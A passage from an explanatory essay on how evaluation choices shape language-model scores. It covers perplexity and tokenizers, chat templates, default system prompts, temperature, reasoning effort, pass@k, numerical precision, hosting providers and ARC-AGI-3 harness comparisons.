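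Pachocki had already granted that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capabilities without lowering perplexity, and he could fit the table into his account. He could say that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have roughly equal latent ability, and that OpenAI drew out more of it each time. GPT-4.5 would have more latent ability than o3 but less training in how to use it. This may be right. If it is, putting GPT-4.5's base model through o3's later training should produce a model that beats o3. Without such experiments, one could explain away any low score by saying that the model's ability is latent.

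The table also shows that the 0.902 belongs to the base model under o3, a separate set of weights that hardly anyone uses. An assessor could compute the log-perplexity of the deployed weights instead, but they were later trained to write a different kind of text, such as replies to users. A worse figure on raw code would therefore not show that the model had become less able.

The index scores in Kaplan's comparison come from running the models on tasks. As 机器之心 notes, Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration but ran OpenAI's models in their public configurations, so comparisons between the two companies' models are unreliable. This matters less for the four OpenAI models in the table, where the rise from 127 to 149 is too large to be explained by a detail of the set-up.

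Another drawback is that a developer who wanted to stay under a limit could worsen its model's loss at almost no commercial cost. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, and letting the format of the evaluation text drift away from that of the training text. A format mismatch can also distort a comparison made in good faith, because a model trained on little text in a given format predicts that format badly, even if its training covered the content well. His remaining objection, which concerns policy more than measurement, is that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

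It is also unclear how to interpret changes in the figure over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The capabilities index did not speed up as much, so a fall of 0.1 in log-perplexity does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because OpenAI's held-back text is small. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power.

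### What the assessor still has to choose

The largest remaining choice is which text to use. Pachocki used code because OpenAI relies most on the figure for code, and he acknowledges that it would be a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. The text is also private, so outsiders other than Microsoft can't repeat the measurement. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its own MAI-2 Base on the same text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819.

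The assessor must also decide whether to score the first token. In the worked example, the first "2" has nothing before it, but some models have a special starting token from which to predict it. If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.01 after that token, including the prediction raises *L* from 0.826 to 1.30. In a text of a million tokens, one bad prediction at the start would not noticeably change *L*.

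The same problem returns, however, wherever the software cuts a long text into pieces that fit the model's context length, the number of tokens it can take in at once. The tokens at the start of each piece are harder to predict because they have little text before them. Overlapping the pieces helps, because the software can then score only the tokens that have plenty of text before them. In its guide to perplexity, Hugging Face tests both methods with a version of GPT-2 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Overlap lowers the perplexity from about 19.4 to about 16.4, a fall of 0.17 in log-perplexity. That is twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's figures, although the text is different and GPT-2's context is very short by current standards. The numerical precision of the arithmetic also affects the result, though usually much less.

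*L* also depends on the tokenizer, because it is an average per token and models with different vocabularies cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose model P scores 1.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while model Q scores 0.9 and its tokens average 3.5 bytes. (A byte is one character of plain English text.) A text of 14,000 bytes is 3,500 tokens for P, for a total of 3,500 nats, and 4,000 tokens for Q, for a total of 3,600 nats. P therefore predicts the text better, even though Q has the lower *L*.

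Dividing by bytes removes the problem. If a model's tokens average *b* bytes on the text, then

bits per byte = *L* / (*b* ln 2),

which is 0.361 for P and 0.371 for Q. MAI-2 Base needed no such conversion, because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests bits per byte for comparisons between laboratories that don't share one.

Even figures from a single company may need this correction. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve was not adjusted for this. As a hypothetical example, if the new tokenizer split the same code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.877 on the old scale, and part of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would come from the change of units.

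### Scaffold or units of measurement

Whether these choices amount to a scaffold depends on whether an assessor can undo them by arithmetic. The tokenizer is almost entirely a matter of units. Anyone who knows the number of tokens and bytes can convert the result without running the model again. Putting Q ahead of P because 0.9 is less than 1.0 is like calling six kilometres longer than five miles. The reversal is a mistake, whereas models A and B in the earlier example really did change places between two valid tests. (The conversion is not quite perfect. More than one sequence of tokens can spell the same text, and the usual calculation counts only one of them, which slightly understates the text's probability.)

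Context length is a condition of the measurement, as temperature is for solubility. No formula converts how well a model predicts with 1,000 tokens of context into how well it predicts with 100,000. The ranking of two models can reverse between those lengths if one makes better use of distant text.

The choice of text can also change how models rank, since one model may predict code better and another poetry. But the text is the task, *D* in the formula *S*(*W*, *c*, *D*), and scores are expected to depend on the task.

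The only parts of *c* that remain are an amount of context, a convention for starting, and software that does the arithmetic accurately. A defender of the strong claim can call these a scaffold, but that makes the claim much weaker. The five-step argument depended on the premise that only a configuration can turn tables of probabilities into something a grader can mark, but a grader can compute log-perplexity directly from the tables. It therefore makes sense to speak of testing the model itself when the test is prediction on a stated text with a stated amount of context. However, people usually want to know what a model can do rather than how well it predicts a text, and the figures for GPT-4o and o3 show how loosely the two can be connected.

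### Grading by the probabilities of the answers

Multiple-choice questions bring the probabilities closer to a task, since the software can count the most likely option as the model's choice. But the assessor has to decide how to compare options of different lengths. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.10, and another is four tokens, each with a probability of 0.50 given those before it. The second option's total probability is 0.0625, so the first scores higher. The second scores much higher if the assessor averages per token. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness reports accuracy both with and without an adjustment for length, and the two can differ for the same weights on the same questions. Scoring only the letter of each option avoids this problem, but it requires the model to connect letters with answers, which is a separate skill.

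Linguists can often test a model without asking it a question. To find out whether it has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, they compare the probability of "The keys to the cabinet are here" with that of "The keys to the cabinet is here". The sentences differ in one word, so length hardly matters. They could instead ask the model which sentence is better English. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), using models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. They tested word prediction and judgements of plausibility and grammar, with several wordings of the prompt. Reading the probabilities directly generally gave results at least as good as prompting did. The further a prompt moved from plain next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurements.

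Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on such prompts is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the linguistic knowledge. This is again the distinction between competence and performance, but here the assessor can bypass the prompt and measure the model's predictions directly. The direct method also needs less configuration, which supports the view that the weights contain knowledge that a clumsy prompt can hide.

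The method works best for comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two pieces of text. An exam question still needs surrounding text, which affects the probabilities of the answers. Scoring the answer immediately after the question leaves no room for the step-by-step reasoning that o1 and o3 depend on. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which companies that sell models as a service often restrict.

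### Estimating quality from the weights without any input

The most thorough way to avoid a configuration is to never run the model. Charles Martin, Tongsu Peng and Michael Mahoney tried this in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data* (2021). A neural network consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. For each matrix **W**, they compute the eigenvalues of **W**ᵀ**W**, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. In a well-trained network, a few eigenvalues are typically very large, and the frequency of large eigenvalues λ falls off roughly as λ^(−α). They estimate α for each layer. A smaller α means more very large eigenvalues, which they interpret as a sign that the layer has learned more structure from its data.

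They averaged over a network's layers to get one figure for the whole network. One version weighted each α by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue. They applied such measures to hundreds of published networks, most of them for recognising images. The measures based on α closely tracked reported accuracies within each family of networks that shared an architecture. They also separated well-trained networks from poorly trained ones, which simpler measures of the overall size of the weights often failed to do.

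This is an impressive result for a method that uses no test questions. But the researchers could tell that a small α goes with high quality only by comparing it with test accuracies, which people had obtained by running each network in some set-up. Similarly, a doctor can estimate strength from the thickness of a muscle only because other people have measured both muscles and how much their owners can lift. An estimate calibrated on one kind of test applies to another only to the extent that results on the two are correlated. A single average over layers also can't distinguish a model that is good at arithmetic from one that is good at French.

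A measure can also depend on features of the file that don't affect what the model does. In the architecture that most language models use, some pairs of matrices act one directly after the other. If the first is multiplied by ten and the second divided by ten, the changes cancel. Each α stays the same, but the largest eigenvalue grows by a factor of a hundred for the first matrix and shrinks by the same factor for the second, so the weighted average generally shifts. The original and rescaled files would then receive different quality scores while giving identical probabilities for every text.

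## Asking the model a single question

Most evaluations need the model to answer something, and the simplest consist of one question and one reply, with no tools or earlier steps to track. GPQA-Diamond, a popular test of this kind, has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Even a test this simple leaves the assessor with decisions to make.

### One question, four versions

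Epoch AI compared the text that four public testing libraries put around each question.

| Library | Text around the question | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Asks for the correct answer and ends with "Let's think step by step:" | None | 0, for models behind an online service |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line such as "Answer: C" | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
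| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Asks, after the options, for a final answer of A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | Asks for a last line such as "Answer: C" and says nothing about steps | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Asking an older chat model to think step by step makes it write out its working, which usually helps. Reasoning models such as gpt-oss do this without being asked. Asking for a last line in a set format helps the grader, which is often a simple program that searches the reply for that pattern.

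An assessor who wants the bare question could delete all of this, but that would create a fifth version. The model might then discuss all four options without naming a letter, and the grader would have to guess what the reply meant or mark it wrong.

A single library may also treat models differently. OpenAI's simple-evals sends "You are a helpful assistant." to models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a long system prompt to Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no system message to reasoning models. Qwen, an Alibaba team that openly releases its models, also used different prompts for different models when it tested Qwen3.8-27B on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. According to Qwen's model card, the team tested its own model with one fixed prompt but reported the higher of two prompts' scores for each rival. This favored the rivals, but it means that one row of the table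 compares a score from a single prompt with scores that are the better of two.

### Leaving out the template

The assessor can put the question in the model's own chat template, in someone else's or in none.

Using another model's chat template can hide what a model knows. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model trained with plain-text headings such as "### Instruction:". Its tokenizer has no special tokens for the markers in three popular chat templates, so the model treats those markers as noise. But rewording the instruction within its training format did not recover facts that the model had never learned.

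A model's own template is not always best. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that, in its set-up, applying the template lowered accuracy on all six models tested, usually by a substantial amount. Other researchers had run three of these models with the template applied.

*The Powerless Noise* (2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on this switch. It re-examines a surprising claim that adding random, irrelevant documents to a prompt makes a model's answers more accurate. One model gave these results:

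| | No documents | 14 random documents |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chat template | 14.62% | 67.93% |
| With the chat template | 67.53% | 35.15% |

The random documents raise the score by 53 points without the template and lower it by 32 points with the template, so neither row is a neutral test of whether the documents help.

For Llama 2, an older model, the template lowered accuracy overall. The length limit had cut off 53.6% of the wrong answers with no documents and 68.8% with 14 documents. The same template might have lowered accuracy much less with a higher limit, so an assessor cannot judge one setting without knowing the others.

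According to the manual for lm-evaluation-harness, turning the template on also converts any solved examples before the question into turns in a conversation by default. Some online services accept only a list of messages and apply the template themselves, so the assessor cannot turn it off. Through these services, lm-evaluation-harness cannot grade multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gives each answer.

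### Instructions the assessor did not write

A model may receive a system prompt even when the evaluator leaves it blank. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* gives the default for the Qwen2.5 series: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Such defaults are common, partly because they help a model answer questions like "Who are you?" A copy of the template, *chat template.jinja*, shows that the template uses the first message if it is a system message and otherwise inserts the default.

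According to Qwen's documentation, models from Qwen3 onward have no default system message. Qwen2.5 does have one, so an assessor who tests both "without a system prompt" gives instructions to Qwen2.5 but not to Qwen3. An empty system message removes the default text, but the template still writes the markers for a system message with nothing between them. "No system prompt" can therefore mean three different strings for the same Qwen2.5 weights, depending on whether the assessor leaves the default message in place, supplies an empty one, or edits the template to remove the markers as well.

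The default system prompt can also change after a model's release. In *system prompt*, a Hugging Face discussion, the user xiezipeng pointed out that a Qwen template inserted "You are a helpful assistant." for ordinary requests and a longer text, which told the model to think step by step, for requests with tools. xiezipeng asked whether someone had swapped the two, and the reply was "fixed". Anyone who left the system prompt blank before and after that correction sent different instructions to the same model.

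Even the official default system message for gpt-oss is not one fixed text. The basic message that OpenAI recommends includes the current date, so it changes slightly each day unless the assessor freezes the date. This probably makes no difference to a chemistry question.

### Why temperature zero is not neutral

If any temperature is neutral, it is 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Many assessors instead set it to 0, because greedy decoding involves no random draws and should give the same reply every time. For a one-token answer, temperature 0 shows how often the right token is the most likely, while temperature 1 shows the right token's average probability.

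Taking a model's most probable token as its answer can rank models differently from sampling the answer. Suppose model M gives the right token a probability of 60% on every question, while model N gives it 90% on four fifths of the questions and 0% on the others. M scores 100% and N scores 80% if the most probable token is the answer, but if the answer is sampled from these probabilities, M scores 60% on average and N scores 72%.

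| | Greedy decoding | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 100 | 60 |
| Model N | 80 | 72 |

M wins under greedy decoding and N wins under sampling. Both results are correct descriptions of the weights.

In a long reply, choosing the most likely token at each step may not lead to the most likely answer. For example, a model might start its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, where the first always ends in answer C and the other two always end in B. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would take the first route and answer C every time, even though sampling at temperature 1 would give B 60% of the time.

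Some developers advise against greedy decoding. Lambert's lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, quotes a warning from Qwen's model cards, "DO NOT use greedy decoding", and adds that reasoning models need a temperature above 0 for their best scores. For Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons before it answers and 0.7 when it does not.

Qwen also recommends settings that limit which tokens can be sampled. One, top-k, keeps only the 20 most likely tokens. Another, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total, 0.95 with reasoning and 0.80 without. Because these settings remove unlikely tokens, sampling at Qwen's recommended temperature of 1.0 is not the same as sampling from the probabilities the model computes. For use without reasoning, Qwen also recommends a penalty on tokens that have already appeared.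 This reduces endless repetition, but Qwen warns that a high value can make the model mix languages.

An assessor using an online service may not be able to follow such advice, because the software that applies these settings runs on the provider's computers. Epoch AI found that providers differ in which sampling settings they support. If a provider does not let customers set the temperature, the provider chooses it.

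### Effort and the number of tries

For a reasoning model, the amount of reasoning can matter more than anything discussed so far. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the accuracy of both models on GPQA-Diamond, without tools, at each level of effort:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% |

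The larger model scores higher at every effort level, but the smaller model at high effort scores higher than the larger one at low effort. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b scores 50.4% at low effort and 92.5% at high effort.

The assessor changes how long the model reasons by writing a few words, such as "Reasoning: low", in the system message. Unlike most changes of wording, this one has a large effect by design, because OpenAI trained the models to follow this line.

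If the effort line is left out, gpt-oss defaults to medium effort and Qwen3.8-27B to its highest level, "xhigh". According to a discussion about the template on Qwen's page, leaving the setting alone inserts an instruction for xhigh into the prompt, whereas choosing medium inserts no instruction. An assessor who wants to send Qwen no effort instruction therefore has to set the effort to medium.

In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, describes running the model on a personal computer and asking it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With the default effort, the model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and took 21 minutes. With reasoning off, it took a little over two minutes and drew a worse bicycle. The program Willison used to run the model had a default limit of 8,192 tokens, which the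 reasoning used up even on ordinary problems. An assessor who kept both defaults would have graded many replies that stopped before the answer.

The assessor must also decide how many tries the model gets and how to combine them. One common measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. To estimate it for a question, the assessor runs *n* tries, counts the *r* correct ones and computes

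pass@*k* = 1 − (*n* − *r* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*).

"*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* tries out of *n*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* tries picked from the *n* all failed. The result for a whole test is the average over its questions.

Suppose a model gets a question right in 3 of 10 tries, so its pass@1 is 30%. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten tries, 21 contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. Putting the 30% into the formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 83.2%. Lambert warns that this shortcut is biased, and on average its result is too low.

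The same model can therefore score 30% or 92% on the same question. GPQA-Diamond scores usually come from a single try or an average over several. This makes sense because each question has four options, so someone guessing at random has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries. On problems that are hard to guess, such as writing a working program, pass@*k* is more informative.

The number of tries affects which temperature is best. Lambert notes that a higher temperature can lower pass@1 and raise pass@100, since more varied attempts are worse on average but more likely to include a success. The number of tries can also affect comparisons between models. On ClawEval-MM, a test of tool use with images, Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.7-Plus tie at 57.4 on pass@3, but Qwen3.7-Plus leads 60.1 to 56.9 on average score.

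### Rounding, batching and hosting

Even with every setting discussed so far fixed and the temperature at 0, the same question often gets different answers, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The 16-bit format that most models run in can only represent numbers just above 1 in steps of about 0.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total is 1.

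Such errors matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues compared two runs of the same question at the point where the replies diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, the rest of the reasoning can change too.

Researchers ran four small models under greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of requests a computer processes together). One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. The 9.15-point figure is large partly because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

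Batch size is a problem for users of an online service because it depends on how many other customers send requests at the same moment. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which identified batching as a main reason that services give varying replies at temperature 0. Specially written software can make the results identical for any batch size. Differences in precision are harder to correct. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a correction that brings the outputs at different precisions closer together but does not guarantee that they match. It reduced speed by less than 4% in the conditions tested.

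Unlike the other settings, rounding favours the view that one can evaluate "the model itself". More precise arithmetic brings the runs closer together, towards the result that exact arithmetic would give, so the deviations are errors in the ordinary sense. Temperature has no correct value to approach, because 0.5 is not a less accurate version of 1.

This holds only while the weights stay the same. People often round the weights too, so that a model fits on a small computer. This is called quantization. Willison's copy of Qwen3.8-27B took up 17 gigabytes, whereas 27 billion weights at 16 bits each would need about 54, so his copy had different weights under the same name. OpenAI rounded the weights of gpt-oss itself during the later stages of training and stores most of them in about four bits each, so the rounded weights are that model's official ones.

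Many companies host the same openly released weights, so a model's score can also depend on the provider. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, kept everything else constant and averaged four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model. Providers did worse with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the more established Qwen3.

The causes were mostly faults. Some providers refused requests because of traffic limits, returned empty replies or cut replies off below the length they advertised. gpt-oss-120b can need more than 32,000 tokens to answer these questions properly, and Epoch AI dropped the providers that did not allow enough. The intermediary that sent requests to Amazon's service did not pass on the effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted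 it as a wrong answer if it still failed, a harsher rule than it uses for its published scores. The differences therefore include failures in which the weights never produced an answer.

Lambert mentions an even larger fault, in which three bugs in vLLM, a program that many providers use to run models, kept Kimi K2's rate of successful tool calls below 20%. After engineers fixed them, the rate was 99.9% with the same weights, so the bugs had been masking an ability the model already had. Evaluators can often find such faults by comparing results with those from the developer's own service, although Epoch AI notes that they may not want to send it private test questions.

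### How much the settings matter

Some of these effects, other than outright faults, may be small for current models. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss at high effort with different prompts and temperatures, and average scores on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. It did not find the differences statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when it repeated a single setup.

If a model's accuracy is *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 77% on 198 questions, this is 3.0 points, so the range of 74% to 80% is one standard error either side of 77%.

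That figure is slightly too pessimistic here. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty: how much a score would change with new questions of the same kind, and how much it changes when the assessor runs the same questions again. Two prompts tested on the same 198 questions share any luck in the choice of questions, so only the second kind matters for comparing them. The standard deviation between single runs would reach 3 points only if the model had the same 77% chance of answering each question correctly. Some questions are easy for real models and others are nearly impossible, which makes repeated runs more alike. Lambert reports a typical standard deviation of 1.48 points between runs on GPQA.

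With noise of that size, an assessor would need about nine runs of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Epoch AI's result is good evidence against an effect of 15 points but only weak evidence against one of 2 or 3.

Earlier studies found much larger effects. Biderman and colleagues, who develop lm-evaluation-harness, tested base models and early open models on the ARC science questions in two ways. They either compared the probabilities of the full answers ("cloze") or listed the options and compared only the probabilities of their letters.

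| | Cloze | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |

The second style works well for the first two models, but the other two fall to roughly the level of guessing. On an easier set of ARC questions, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in the cloze style and 26.5% with lettered options. Biderman and colleagues looked at its outputs and found that it was failing to follow the format. They add that if lettered options had been the standard at the time, researchers might have wrongly blamed its training data.

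In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings each, always with greedy decoding. When the software compared the probabilities of the options, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out an answer and a second language model judged it, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent across wordings, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical order.

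This is strong evidence that older methods exaggerated the effect of wording. But for multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues changed more than the grader. They also switched from comparing the probabilities of fixed options to letting the model write a reply, so part of the improvement came from a change of configuration. The grader's effect is clearer in the tests where both graders marked written answers. On a set of mathematics problems, a carefully built rule-based grader was already about as stable as the language-model judge. On questions about stories, where the rule-based grader counted matching words, the judge made the rankings considerably more consistent. The judge also needs its own prompt and settings, although replacing one judge with another made little difference on ARC.

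GPQA-Diamond was the least reassuring of the six benchmarks. Among the four open models, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.50, even with the judge. Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 of the questions under all 12 wordings. For 48% of the questions, the model was right under some wordings and wrong under others. Requiring all 12 results to match is a demanding standard, but the finding shows that a steady average can hide many changes on individual questions. If a new wording makes the model miss ten questions it used to get right and get right ten it used to miss, the score stays the same.

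A prompt's wording matters most when the software forces an immediate answer, when the format is unlike anything in the model's training, or when the grader accepts only one form of reply. It matters less when a recent model can reason at length in its own template and a capable grader reads the result. *The Powerless Noise* shows that templates can still have large effects. Changing the reasoning effort also still changes gpt-oss-120b's score on GPQA-Diamond by 13 points.

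If every permitted wording and temperature gave nearly the same score, the practical problem would be less serious. The fixed, best, average and worst readings would nearly agree, and an assessor could safely compare two models that were 15 points apart. The logical point would still hold, because every score would still be obtained with a prompt. Each of Epoch AI's runs used a template, a rule for choosing tokens and a level of effort.

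## Running the model as an agent

Unlike the questions in a multiple-choice test, each step in an agent run depends on earlier ones, so someone has to decide how much of those steps the model sees. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest test of whether an evaluator can avoid such decisions, because its makers set out to score models without a harness.

### Official scores with "no harness"

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, sets out a scoring rule that rewards learning quickly. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model earns

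(*h*/*a*)²

for that level, up to a cap slightly above full marks. A model that needs twice as many actions as people earns 25%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, later levels count for more than early ones, and the final score is the average over all games.

The benchmark has 135 games. The foundation has published 25 of the easier ones as a demonstration, uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for its own competition. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, human testers had beaten every game, but no model had beaten any. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private set.

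The paper announces that the official leaderboard "will not use a harness to report official scores". But it also prints a system prompt and several rules for running the games:

| Decision | Rule in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A short system prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win |
| Reading the output | The last action in the model's reply counts as its move |
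| Memory | The model's whole reply carries over to the next turn |
| Tools | The foundation supplies none |
| Stopping | A level ends after five times the typical human number of actions |

Software that follows these rules is a harness in the ordinary sense, because it builds the prompts, carries memory between steps and decides when to stop. The foundation wanted to exclude help designed specifically for these games.

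It had good reasons for this. It released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on those games can mean. This is a real example of the harness with the answer key, since the model contributes nothing to the score.

The foundation also hired researchers to build more general harnesses, aimed at three of the public games, and then tried these harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness that a team at Duke had built and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the same model scored 0.0% either way. The paper concludes that the models could read the grids well enough to play, and that engineered harnesses are a poor measure of general intelligence because their benefits do not carry over to unfamiliar games.

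The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the paper lists as the researchers' targets. If that list is complete, the Duke harness carried over to one unfamiliar game but not to another. The two results show that a score of zero without the harness could mean two different things. The weights could do much of what was needed on TR87 once they had suitable support, but this particular harness was not enough on BP35.

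Banning special harnesses also cannot stop a developer from training a model for the benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the benchmark's format had become public. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, it improved much less over its predecessor. This difference is consistent with training on puzzles similar to the benchmark's, but does not prove it.

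### The reasoning that the harness discarded

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set the previous record on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, with a score of 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the benchmark's official software.

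GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each reply. The official harness kept each reply for later turns but discarded the reasoning. On each move, the model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model could no longer see its early moves.

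OpenAI wrote a new harness that used two features of its own service. Retained reasoning puts the model's earlier reasoning back into the prompt, and compaction replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses both features in its products. With the new harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

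Both runs used the same weights, and neither feature contains any information about the games. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two features, so its figures don't show how much each one contributed. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, but the foundation's own tests of a later model soon found similar results.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, so it can't be compared directly with its 7.8% or Opus 5's 30.2%, which both come from the harder semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless compares the 38.3% with the 30.2%. If the new harness had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score in the same proportion as its public score, the model would have scored about 22%, still below Opus 5. That is a rough guess, but it shows that OpenAI's experiment did not settle which model was better.

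The official scores did not settle the matter either. According to The Decoder, one point in dispute was whether the foundation had run OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. If it had, the two models played with different amounts of memory under nominally the same rules. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings of the kind OpenAI had used.

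### Two scores for the same weights

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the foundation tested it in two ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls its own minimal set-up the "Standard harness", a change from March, when official scores had "no harness". In this set-up, the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The other set-up, the "Provider Adapter", keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. These are the results on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100:

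| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level.

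In the table, the effect of reasoning effort depends heavily on the harness. Going from low to max adds 45 points in the Standard harness, while the six scores with the adapter all lie within 3.2 points of each other. The adapter scores vary so little partly because they are close to 100%, which leaves little room for improvement, so a harder set of games might show a larger effect. Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

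OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. Many outlets compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was measured under the Standard harness. TNW was one of them, and later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large gain, but comparing scores from different harnesses made it look 37 points larger.

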